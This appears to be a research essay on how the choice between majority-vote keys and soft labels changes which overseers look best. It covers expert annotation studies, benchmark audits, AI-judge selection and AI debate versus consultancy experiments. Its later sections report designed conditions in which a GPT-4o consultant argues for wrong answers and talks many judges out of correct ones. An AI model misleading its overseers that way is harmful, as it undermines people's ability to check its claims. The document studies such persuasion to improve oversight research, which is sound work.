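To separate slips from real differences, an experimenter can ask experts for their reasons and return to those reasons once the experts have partly forgotten what they wrote. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* with 500 of the contested sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues had relabelled. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, gave each pair one or more of the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither", and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label.

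At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with names removed. They judged separately whether each explanation made sense for its label, and they didn't have to reach a consensus. The table shows what remained after this step. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Whose approval counts | Explanations kept | Distinct labels kept | Labels per pair | Agreement |
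| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody's (all first answers) | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| the person who wrote it | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. By that definition, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. Annotators rejected at least one of their own explanations on 188 of the 500 pairs. Much of the variation on contested items was therefore error by the annotators' own judgment, but much of it was legitimate disagreement, since pairs still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels after the annotators had withdrawn their mistakes.

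One pair shows how the second round can distinguish between two labels that got one vote each. The first sentence says that newspaper preprints might be priced as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", one chose "follows" and one chose "contradicts". In the second round, all four rejected the explanation for "follows", including the annotator who wrote it. The annotator who chose "contradicts" also withdrew that label, but two colleagues found it reasonable.

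Votes contain some information about errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues picked the 100 labels with the fewest votes among the four annotators, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Picking the 100 labels that colleagues supported least in the second round found 47, and GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, found 46. The votes of 100 crowd workers found only 35, which the researchers take as a sign that a few trained annotators are better than a crowd. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd, because the four annotators themselves defined the errors when they reconsidered their own labels. Even with the best of these methods, more than half of the labels picked were ones that an annotator still stood by.

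The definition can't detect a misconception. An expert who subtracts $100 twice in March will probably approve of the calculation in April.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data using two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the odds of one were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs. When it meant rejecting one's own explanation, the odds were about a third lower on those pairs. People who disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous pair were, if anything, more likely than usual to stand by what they had written. A consensus key would have marked many of them wrong. (The nine-fold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves.)

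Chew and colleagues also modelled who approved of whose explanations. Approval should depend mostly on the sentence pair if annotators found some pairs hard, whereas certain people should keep approving of each other's explanations if they held different but coherent views. The variance was 0.94 between sentence pairs, 1.16 between strict and lenient judges, and only 0.23 from particular combinations of author and judge. They treat the last component as the mark of legitimate variation and conclude that the task has several valid answers more often than one. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because strictness isn't a different reading of a sentence and the 16 combinations include the four in which people judged their own explanations.

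They also warn that patterns of agreement can't distinguish a school of thought from a shared mistake. Two annotators may agree regularly because both use a bad shortcut, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common must mean the same thing. A stable group of dissenters could also be the only specialists on the panel.

### What experts were thinking in concordance tests

Two of the three researchers who criticised the scoring of the script concordance test in 2013 later helped to question a panel about its answers. In *Experts’ responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten Argentine gastroenterologists to answer 15 cases again, nine months after their original answers had helped to set the scoring key. The experts then explained their reasoning and reacted to their colleagues' views.

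The doctors' new answers matched their old ones poorly. Agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and near misses count as partial matches. Differences in experience between doctors can't explain why a doctor disagrees with their own earlier answer. Some of the spread in the original key must therefore have come from doctors answering inconsistently, and this raised or lowered examinees' scores.

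Other splits came from the questions. In 30 of 150 instances, the expert would not normally have considered the proposed action at all, and in 54 the expert would have collected more information first. The answer scale had no option for either response. Even when groups of experts agreed on how a new finding changed the case for an action, they disagreed 89% of the time about how suitable the action had been before the finding. A doctor who answered "more appropriate" might still have thought the action was a bad idea.

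The interviews also gave the test's designers some support, because experts often had local conditions in mind, such as what their own hospital could offer, and two answers that differed for this reason could both be right. Disagreement within a single panel therefore came from slips, unclear questions and legitimate differences, and aggregate scoring gave credit for all three by the same formula.

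Wan and colleagues had removed badly split questions in advance, and their students nearly always had sound reasons for answers that earned credit. The students' written explanations still helped reveal faults that the panel had missed. One question described a man with three days of stomach pain and asked whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy, an examination with a camera, more or less appropriate. The panel's most common answer was "much less appropriate". Some students assumed that the pain had come back or persisted, so they answered that it was more appropriate and earned no credit. Their reasoning was sound on that assumption. The examiners rewrote the case to say that the man had never had such pain before.

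This would have looked like ignorance from the scores alone. Agreement on a panel can also be misleading, since experts can all read an ambiguous question the same way.

### Showing experts the intended answer

GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, uses a more direct check. Specialists answered questions written by others in their field, then saw and commented on each writer's answer and explanation. Their own answers had matched the writer's 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, they explicitly described a mistake they had made. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

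This leaves 26% of cases unexplained. Some of those questions were probably faulty, and on others the validator had made a mistake without describing it. A soft label based on the first answers would have counted the full 35% of answers that dissented as evidence of doubt about the key, including the nine percentage points that the validators themselves withdrew.

A validator's admission of a mistake doesn't prove that the question was sound. On one quantum computing question, the first validator conceded a careless error and praised the question, but the second pointed out that it wrongly gave a quantum state a property that only operations on states can have. The keyed answer was still the best option. Someone who has just seen a confident explanation may not look hard for flaws in it.

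GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of the set, keeps only the questions that both validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other missed through a clear mistake. Later audits have not settled how many of its answer keys are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks 19,164 test questions by how suspicious their keys look, based on how models answered them. It flagged 874 questions, including six of the 165 it covers from Diamond, about as many as expected by chance. On these six, weak models guessed, while strong models agreed on an answer other than the key. The paper still treats the key as correct, on the grounds that non-specialists cannot reliably judge such questions, and suggests that the strong models fell for well-designed wrong options.

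*From Small to Large* (2026), another audit, interprets the same pattern in the opposite way. It had one model check the answer keys of medical questions without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined every complaint. Complaints stood for 59 of the 94 questions where at least eight of twelve models had chosen the same non-keyed answer and none had chosen the key. They stood for 60 of the 445 questions where the four leading models merely disagreed with each other. Of those 60 questions, four had wrong keys, two had outdated keys, 15 had an equally defensible alternative, and 39 were ambiguous or flawed.

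Disagreement between models was only a weak sign of a faulty question. The complaint was upheld for about 13% of the questions on which models disagreed, compared with 63% of those on which they converged on a rejected answer. But both checks relied on models, which may share the mistakes they are supposed to find. The flagged questions have been released for clinicians to review. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* divides the work more sensibly, by using statistics on models' answers to select fifty suspicious questions and having an expert decide what is wrong with them.

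By September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard matched the answer key on 95.45% of questions. This is some evidence that few of the key's answers are wrong, because a model can match a wrong answer only by luck, by making the same mistake as the question writer, or by having seen the answer in training. The last possibility is hard to rule out for such a well-known test.

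### When a biopsy gives the answer

None of these studies could determine for certain when a majority of experts was wrong. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) come closer in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, a study of skin lesions. They trained five image-recognition models on photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. All five models got the same 823 images wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, all five would have been wrong on about three images at most.

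Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that every model had classified correctly. Cino and colleagues compared the panel's majority diagnosis with the label in the dataset, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the panel and the labels would match if each assigned diagnoses at random but kept its actual rate for each diagnosis. Images of poor quality or without a majority diagnosis don't count.

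| | Control images | Difficult images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority diagnosis matches the label | 49 of 74 (66.2%) | 45 of 152 (29.6%) |
| Chance agreement | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Kappa between majority and label | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.456 | 0.275 |

A kappa of 0.08 means the panel's majority barely improved on chance. Part of the fall comes from the mix of diseases, because melanoma and ordinary moles dominate the difficult set and make chance matches more likely. If chance agreement were as low as in the control set, the difficult images would have a kappa of about 0.19, which is still very low.

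The result means little if the labels are wrong, and choosing images on which five models contradict the label makes wrong labels more likely. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images. For 245 of these, the label came from examining the tissue under a microscope, the best standard available. Mislabelled images are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall.

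The paper attributes it to "intrinsic ambiguity" and partly to poor image quality. That is surely right for the blurred photographs, which resemble the mole in the four examples. But the last row of the table shows that the dermatologists agreed with each other noticeably more than their majority agreed with the labels, though the comparison is rough because the two kappas use different formulas and sets of images. If the photographs had merely lacked information, the votes should have scattered, but some images seem to have led experienced doctors to the same wrong answer. None of the 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, got a correct majority diagnosis. Of 58 melanomas, the panel recognised 31 and called 18 ordinary moles.

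An overseer who correctly diagnosed those 18 melanomas would have disagreed with most of the panel, and a majority-vote key would have marked all 18 answers wrong. A soft label would have given each answer credit equal to melanoma's share of the votes, which is better but still less than the mistaken diagnosis would have earned. Adding more dermatologists would only have made the wrong answer look better established on images like these.

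### Choosing a remedy

Each way of collecting more evidence works on some causes of a split and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Slips | Shared misconception | Ambiguous question | Unsettled evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More independent experts | outvotes them | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Same experts judge anonymous explanations | authors withdraw them | works if the minority's reasons persuade | both answers survive | both answers survive |
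| Adjudicator who answers before seeing the votes | usually catches them | works if the adjudicator doesn't share it | may pick one reading | may pick one answer |
| Outcome known later | reveals them | reveals it | no effect | supplies the answer |

An outcome is the strongest evidence when it exists. It shows which answer was true, but not whether anyone could have known at the time. If the mole turns out to be cancerous, the three experts who called it harmless were not necessarily careless, since 60% of such moles are harmless. An overseer's probabilities should be scored against outcomes over many cases.

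Having annotators judge explanations takes a manageable amount of extra time. In the sentence-pair study, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, when they judged the explanations, so the second round added a little over half to the annotation time. Since a slip and a legitimate minority view are easy to confuse by vote count, this is probably a better use of specialists' time than adding a few more votes.

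Adjudicators need a safeguard against simply agreeing with the answer key. In *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), experts certified 150 small programs that generate engineering problems with worked solutions. Three experts in each of five branches solved one problem from every program by hand before they saw its solution. Of the 504 comparable results, 459 matched within 1%. The experts also reviewed four deliberately faulty programs per branch without knowing which they were, and every expert rejected all four. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but they let an experimenter measure how often experts detect faults instead of trusting that they do.

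Experts also caught real problems in the first round, when a majority rejected 15 of the 147 programs that three AI judges had passed. All 150 programs eventually won unanimous approval, but only after six rounds. Unanimity in the sixth round is weaker evidence than unanimity in the first, because by then the reviewers know that the process ends when they stop objecting.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for judgments that can't be checked by calculation. The team, who work at or with Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, first applied it to AI-generated news. Two experts label each item independently, and a senior expert settles any difference. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team assumes its definition is ambiguous and rewrites it. If the experts understand the standard and still differ, the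 team calls this "reasonable pluralism" and refers the item to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it can't agree.

Rewriting the standard is the right response to an ambiguous question. The final vote is harder to defend, because it assigns a single correct answer to the items that the protocol has just identified as having more than one reasonable answer. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that single labels lose meaningful ambiguity and plan to record it in future. The protocol also has no test for which kind of disagreement a panel has. A second round like the one in the sentence-pair study would help. If each side accepts the other's explanation as reasonable, the item can keep a soft label. If each side rejects the other's explanation, someone may be wrong, and the item needs outside evidence.

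Open discussion is quicker than any of this, and it can remove errors that nobody would find alone. It works when one person can point to something that the others can check, such as a unit, a line of arithmetic or a lesion in the corner of a photograph. Even a minority can then persuade the rest. One expert who works through the machine's depreciation aloud should lead all three who answered $800 to change their answers. The eye specialists whom Krause and colleagues studied corrected some errors this way, when discussion revealed that dust had been mistaken for disease.

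Nobody has such a fact to offer about the mole. If the panel still ends up unanimous, the dissenters have deferred to the majority, to a senior colleague or to a new convention, and the new label is worse than the original. Suppose five independent experts are each right 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A 3–2 vote for yes then makes the probability of yes 0.80. If the two dissenters give way without learning anything new, and the experimenter treats the result as five independent votes, the same calculation gives 0.999.

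The gastroenterologists changed their preferred answer in 30 of 150 instances after seeing their colleagues' reasoning. They could have learned from it or deferred to it, and the cases had no verified answers that would show which. They rated the alternative answers as only moderately compelling on average (2.93 out of 5), so they weren't accepting everything they read.

An experimenter can test whether discussion removes errors or produces conformity by including questions with verified answers and collecting the experts' private answers before and after the discussion. The informative questions are those that the majority initially gets wrong. On these questions, some panels should move to the minority's answer if discussion removes errors, but they will become unanimous and stay wrong if it produces conformity.

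## How the choice of label changes which overseer looks best

Experimenters usually score overseers to choose between them, or to find out whether a method such as debate helps them judge. A standard that lowers every overseer's score equally doesn't affect these comparisons. But ordinary differences in ability can cause a single key and a soft label to rank the same overseers in opposite orders.

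### Two groups on the same hundred questions

Suppose five experts answer 100 yes/no questions. They all agree on 60 and split 3–2 on the other 40. Two groups of overseers then judge the same questions, perhaps one with an AI assistant and one without. Group A gives the panel's majority answer on 90% of the unanimous questions and 50% of the split ones, while Group B gives it on 80% and 75%.

Against a single key, A scores 54 + 20 = 74% and B scores 48 + 30 = 78%. Under expected accuracy, a majority answer on a contested question scores 0.6 and a minority answer scores 0.4. A still gets 20 points from the contested questions (20 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4), so its total stays at 74%. B gets 22 points (30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4) instead of 30, so its total falls to 70%.

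If the contested questions have true answers, the right ranking depends on r, the fraction of those questions on which the majority is correct. We assume that unanimous panels are always correct and that neither group can tell when a majority is wrong. A is then right on half of the contested questions whatever r is, so its true accuracy is 74%. B's true accuracy, in percent, is 48 + 40 × (0.75r + 0.25(1 − r)), or 58 + 20r. The groups tie when r is 0.80. The single key ranks them correctly when r is higher than that, and expected accuracy does when r is lower.

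If the experts are independent and each is right 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, a 3–2 majority is also correct 80% of the time. It would be correct less often if many of the splits came from a widespread misconception. So we can't tell from the votes alone which ranking is right.

The assumption that neither group can spot the majority's mistakes may also be wrong. If the majority erred on 20 of the 40 contested questions and A took the minority side on exactly those 20, A would be right on all 40. Its true accuracy would then be 94%, but it would still score 74% under both standards.

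If the contested questions have no true answers, A is the better group. Its verdicts match a randomly drawn expert more often, and it contradicts a unanimous panel on 6 questions, compared with 12 for B. If the experts regard both answers to the contested questions as defensible, neither group can make a mistake on them, and A leads by 94% to 88%. B leads under the single key only because it guesses more often which way a divided panel leaned.

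| How the contested questions count | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answer is correct (single key) | 74% | 78% |
| Majority answer is correct 80% of the time | 74% | 74% |
| Each answer earns its vote share (expected accuracy) | 74% | 70% |
| Both answers are acceptable | 94% | 88% |

The mix of questions affects the ranking as much as the standard does. If the overseers' abilities stayed the same, A would lead under the single key on any test with fewer than 29% contested questions, and under expected accuracy on any test with fewer than 67%. Between those limits, the two standards give different winners. An experimenter who picks hard questions could therefore change the winner without meaning to.

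### Forced choices and the ranking of AI judges

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest direct evidence on AI overseers. It covers language models that rate other models' output for properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Developers usually choose such a judge by collecting several human ratings of each output, treating the majority rating as the correct answer, and picking the model that matches it most often.

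The paper's main objection is to forced-choice rating, in which a rater has to pick one option even if two seem reasonable. A response set includes both options in that case. On a yes/no question about toxicity, the response set can be "yes", "no" or "both".

Guerdan and colleagues break the votes on an item into three parts. The first is real disagreement, meaning the response sets that raters would consistently give if they worked carefully. The second is error, which turns some of those sets into others. The third is the forced-choice effect, which is how raters who accept several options settle on one. In matrix form,

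vote shares = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set, E gives the chance that a rater who holds one set reports another, and F gives the chance that a rater who reports a set picks each option in it.

Suppose that of 100 experts, 70 accept only yes, 10 accept only no, and 20 accept both. Each expert who accepts only one answer has a 10% chance of recording the other by mistake, and those who accept both pick each answer half the time. On average, 74 vote yes and 26 vote no. Of the 26 who vote no, 9 reject yes, 7 meant to vote yes, and 10 accept either answer. The soft label of 74/26 counts all 26 no votes the same way.

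More votes can't undo this mixing. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no errors, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the options and instructions leave no rater with two valid choices. A 60/40 vote for yes could come from 60% of experts who accept only yes and 40% who accept only no, or from 20% who accept only yes and 80% who accept both and choose at random. The remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

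They also prove that two measures are guaranteed to rank all judges the same way only if one is an increasing function of the other on every item. The single key and expected accuracy fail this condition. Expected accuracy gives a match with the key 1 on a unanimous question and 0.6 after a 3–2 vote, while the single key gives 1 in both cases. Groups A and B are an example of the reversal the theorem predicts.

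Comparing forced choices can favor a judge model that makes the wrong decision over one that, like human raters, sometimes accepts both answers. For example, a filter might block a comment if at least half of human raters would accept calling it toxic. On one comment, 40% of raters choose "toxic", and 30% of the others would also have accepted that label. The acceptance rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58, so the filter should block the comment. The first judge model chooses "toxic" in 40% of repeated runs and never accepts both answers, so its acceptance rate is 0.40. The second chooses "toxic" in only 30% of runs but would also accept it in half of the rest, for an acceptance rate of 0.65. The first judge matches the raters' forced choices exactly, but only the second correctly blocks the comment, because its acceptance rate is above one half.

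Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. The datasets included sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations, and machine-written summaries rated for qualities such as fluency and factual consistency. Every item had at least three human ratings. For an August 2025 version of the paper, which covered eight models, they ran each model ten times per item in both formats to measure how each model's forced choices related to its response sets.

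They then asked how much performance an experimenter would lose by choosing the judge with the best agreement score instead of the one that did best at the eventual job. One job was filtering content, where the judge should allow or block the same content as the human raters. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a model's answers that are toxic. Choosing by agreement with forced choices, the conventional method, sometimes led to a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

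On toxicity in the August version, Mistral Small was the best judge at filtering but ranked seventh of eight by agreement with forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on that measure. The paper's code repository (lguerdan on GitHub) has a milder example, in which the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth. On the SNLI sentence pairs, the same judge came first on one of the conventional measures and one of the job-based measures, so reversals are common but not universal.

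Soft labels built from forced choices did better than a single key, but they didn't solve the problem. The most reliable measure based on them was the KL divergence of the judge from the human vote shares. It came close to the response-set measure, a squared distance between acceptance rates, when no more than about 20% to 30% of raters who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. Beyond that, the gap grew. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence made the selections worse. For summary fluency, the reversed version picked GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

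That error appeared because the models sometimes accepted both answers as valid, even though the calculation assumed that the human raters never did. When a model had chosen the negative option for fluency, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

The evidence about people is weaker than the headline suggests. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets they compared the judges with. They used a single number for the share of people choosing the negative option who would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the models. Whether people fall in that range is unknown. The 31% loss is also the largest they found, so a typical experimenter would lose less.

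The simulation also used the same acceptance rate for every item in a task. At 30%, a comment that every rater calls harmless would still have a 30% acceptance rate for "toxic". Real raters would presumably accept both answers more often on borderline comments than on obvious ones. Since both jobs were defined in terms of response sets, a measure based on response sets had a built-in advantage. The finding that models differ widely in how they resolve a question with two acceptable answers is the strongest result because it was measured directly.

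An experimenter doesn't have to collect response sets for every item. Choosing judges with a correction estimated from 100 items that had both forced-choice and response-set ratings worked almost as well as knowing the correction perfectly. If only forced choices are available, the August version recommends KL divergence, while the repository recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence. The advice depends on simulated human behaviour, so an experimenter without response sets should check whether the same judge scores best on both measures.

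The repository also contains the claim that response sets filled in carelessly still rank judges reliably, because the raters' errors are the same whichever judge is being compared. This isn't true in general when judges are scored by squared distance. If every expert accepts "yes" but 20% forget to mark it, the panel's label for "yes" is 0.80, so a judge with an acceptance rate of 0.80 will beat one that correctly accepts "yes" every time.

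### How debate experiments score people

Researchers have paid less attention to the label in studies with human overseers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of debate with consultancy. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts checked each claim against journal articles and labelled it true or false. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

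Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, choosing half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The analysis covered 448 sessions of each kind.

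| | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy after, mainstream judges | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy after, sceptical judges | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| Brier score after (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.335 |

All these scores use the single true/false key. The ten-point advantage for debate is about three standard errors, but most of it comes from the mainstream judges. The difference among the sceptical judges is not statistically significant.

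The judges' Brier scores were only slightly better after a debate than the 0.25 someone would get by always reporting 50%, and clearly worse than that after a consultancy. Overconfidence partly explains these poor scores, and it was greatest among judges who gave ratings above 80%. The rating scale may also contribute. The study's lowest confidence band runs from 0 to 40%, but a judge who thinks a true/false answer has only a 40% chance of being right should choose the other answer. Some judges probably used low numbers to mean "I'm not sure", and a Brier score would count those numbers as predictions that their answers were wrong.

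These claims were controversial among the public, but that doesn't show that experts disagreed about them. If a panel of epidemiologists had been unanimous on all 121, the soft labels would have been identical to the key and the result would not have changed. When experts split on a claim, soft labels multiply any difference between two groups in how often they give the majority answer by 2s − 1, where s is the majority's share. Assuming the key always matched the expert majority, debate's ten-point lead would shrink to two points if it came entirely from claims with a 60/40 split, and stay at ten if it came from unanimous claims. The order would reverse only if consultancy were better than debate on the clear claims, as A was better than B.

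But if debate makes people less overconfident on contested claims, a soft label would give it more credit than the key does. For example, a judge who is 90% confident in the majority answer to a claim that split the panel 60/40 has a squared error of 0.01 against the key and 0.09 against the vote share. The published averages can't show whether debate had this effect.

In the experiments with a misleading consultant, only 49.3% of judges who started with the correct answer still had it after the consultant argued against it. This is a serious failure of oversight when the claim has a true answer. But if the expert panel split 60/40 on the claim, a judge who was talked out of the majority answer would lose only 0.2 under expected accuracy. That penalty would be fair if both answers were defensible, but if they weren't, it would make harmful persuasion hard to detect.

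Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study also started from people's prior beliefs and used a single key. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It fell from 51.25% to 48.75% after a consultancy, but this change was not significant. Accuracy before debate was low partly by design, because about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

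These percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, the nine-point gap between the two final scores is little more than one standard error, so the evidence that debate helped people is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

Results for AI judges were mixed. When the judges were not prompted to hold a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall was not quite significant. No domain expert had verified the statements, so some of the changed verdicts may be on pairs where specialists would disagree with each other or reject the answer key. A panel's votes on those pairs would show whether debate had misled the model or persuaded it of a defensible answer.

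The study used panels as overseers, not as the standard for scoring. When people voted and their votes were weighted, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Carro and colleagues compared each group's winning answer with the answer key, though they could have compared the group's votes with those of an expert panel.

### What an experiment with soft labels would need

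Bowman, Michael, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all scored people against one answer per question. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier debate research mentions an experiment on subjective questions, but none that scored overseers against soft labels. Soft-label scoring would be easy to add to existing designs, although it would change what data experimenters collect.

The expert answers have to come first. Each expert should see the full evidence but none of the AI's arguments, since a persuasive debater could otherwise sway both the overseer and the experts who set the standard. The experts should also answer before they discuss anything. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the minority with the right answer had been more confident. Talking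 first could likewise lead a panel's best-informed dissenters to give up their answers.

One vote from each expert is not enough to distinguish the situations in the table for groups A and B. The experimenter should ask each expert for a preferred answer, every answer they would accept, and the probability that the preferred answer is correct. If that takes too long, the experimenter could collect both preferred and acceptable answers for a sample of 100 questions, following the approach that worked for Guerdan and colleagues. Some experts should also review their answers a few weeks later to catch slips. The experimenter should publish the individual answers so that other researchers can build a different label from them.

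Ten experts who spent five minutes on each of the 121 claims would need about 100 hours in total. That is considerable, but Rahman's sessions, which averaged 11 minutes, took about 164 hours in total. Experts cost more per hour than recruits from an online platform, but their labels could be reused in many later experiments.

Some of the questions, including contested ones, need verified answers. Otherwise, the experimenter can't estimate r, the fraction of divided panels whose majority is right, and so can't tell which ranking of A and B is correct. Verified answers to 40 contested questions would estimate r with a standard error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.80, but not 0.75 from 0.80.

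Every condition should use the same questions, because differences in how much the panels disagree would otherwise affect the scores. Elasky and colleagues did this for AI judges by keeping only the questions that had valid results in every format. With human overseers, no one should judge the same question in more than one condition (debate, consultancy or no help). The experimenter should assign overseers at random and have each question judged equally often in each condition.

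Elasky and colleagues also separated two kinds of mistake. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected roughly the same share of right answers. An average score would not show this difference under any choice of label. For training an AI system, approving a wrong answer is usually the worse mistake. On contested questions, the experimenter can report how often overseers approve an answer that most experts reject, and how often they reject one that most experts approve.

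Consultancy also needs a change, because the consultant usually argues for the wrong answer half the time, and a contested question may not have a wrong answer. The experimenter can instead have the consultant argue for the majority side in half the cases and the minority side in the other half, within each level of expert agreement. Comparing the two halves would show how easily a consultant can sway people, and whether people resist more when the experts are unanimous.

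Overseers should record a choice and a probability before and after they get help. A single scale from "certainly no" to "certainly yes", with 50% in the middle, avoids the ambiguity of confidence ratings. Experimenters should ask separately for the probability that the correct answer is yes and the predicted share of experts who would say yes if they want to score both. They can then score the probability against verified answers and the predicted share against the experts' votes.

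The results should give both the single-key score and the score against the soft label, each broken down by level of expert agreement. The breakdown also makes the differences between overseers much easier to detect. Under the single key, A's lead on the clear questions cancels most of B's lead on the contested ones, leaving a gap of four points. If every verdict were independent, it would take about 900 verdicts per group for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Measured separately, A's ten-point lead on clear questions would take about 100 per group, and B's 25-point lead on contested ones about 30. Real experiments would need somewhat more, since verdicts by the same person or on the same question tend to be alike. Readers can also use the separate figures to recalculate both totals for a different mix of questions, such as the mix an overseer would meet in actual use.
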